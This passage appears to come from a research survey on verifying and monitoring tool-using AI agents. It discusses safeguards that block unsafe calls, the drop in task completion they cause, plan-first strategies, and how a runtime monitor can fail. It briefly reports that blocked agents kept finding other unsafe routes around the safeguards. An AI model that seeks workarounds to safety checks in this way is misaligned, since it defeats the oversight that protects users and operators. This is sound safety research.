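Blocking unsafe calls can also leave an agent unable to finish. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this on airline and retail tasks in *The Verifier Tax*. According to Dantas and colleagues, the safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. SOTERIA's agents succeeded much more often on similar tasks, which suggests that how much safeguards reduce task completion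 depends on the design, although the models and tests differ.

Writing a plan first seems to help. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, success fell to at most 40% when the agents acted step by step, mostly without looking at the current state. The task itself was no harder, because an agent in this setting could always write a complete plan and then carry it out. Most failed runs ended when the agent tried an impossible action.

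The tools can also behave differently from the model. If a call returns a result that its contract excludes, SOTERIA stops the run, much as ModelPlex triggers a fail-safe action when a robot's movements don't fit the model. Stopping prevents further calls but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent has cancelled a reservation and the refund tool then returns an excluded result, the passenger has neither a flight nor a refund until somebody intervenes.

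He and his colleagues recommend strict mode when any departure is unacceptable. Strict mode runs only fully proved plans and doesn't use the monitor, so safety depends on the proof and on the tools behaving as their contracts specify. Adding the monitor would provide a second check on the actual calls, but it would use the same formulas, so if a rule were mistranslated, both checks could miss a violation.
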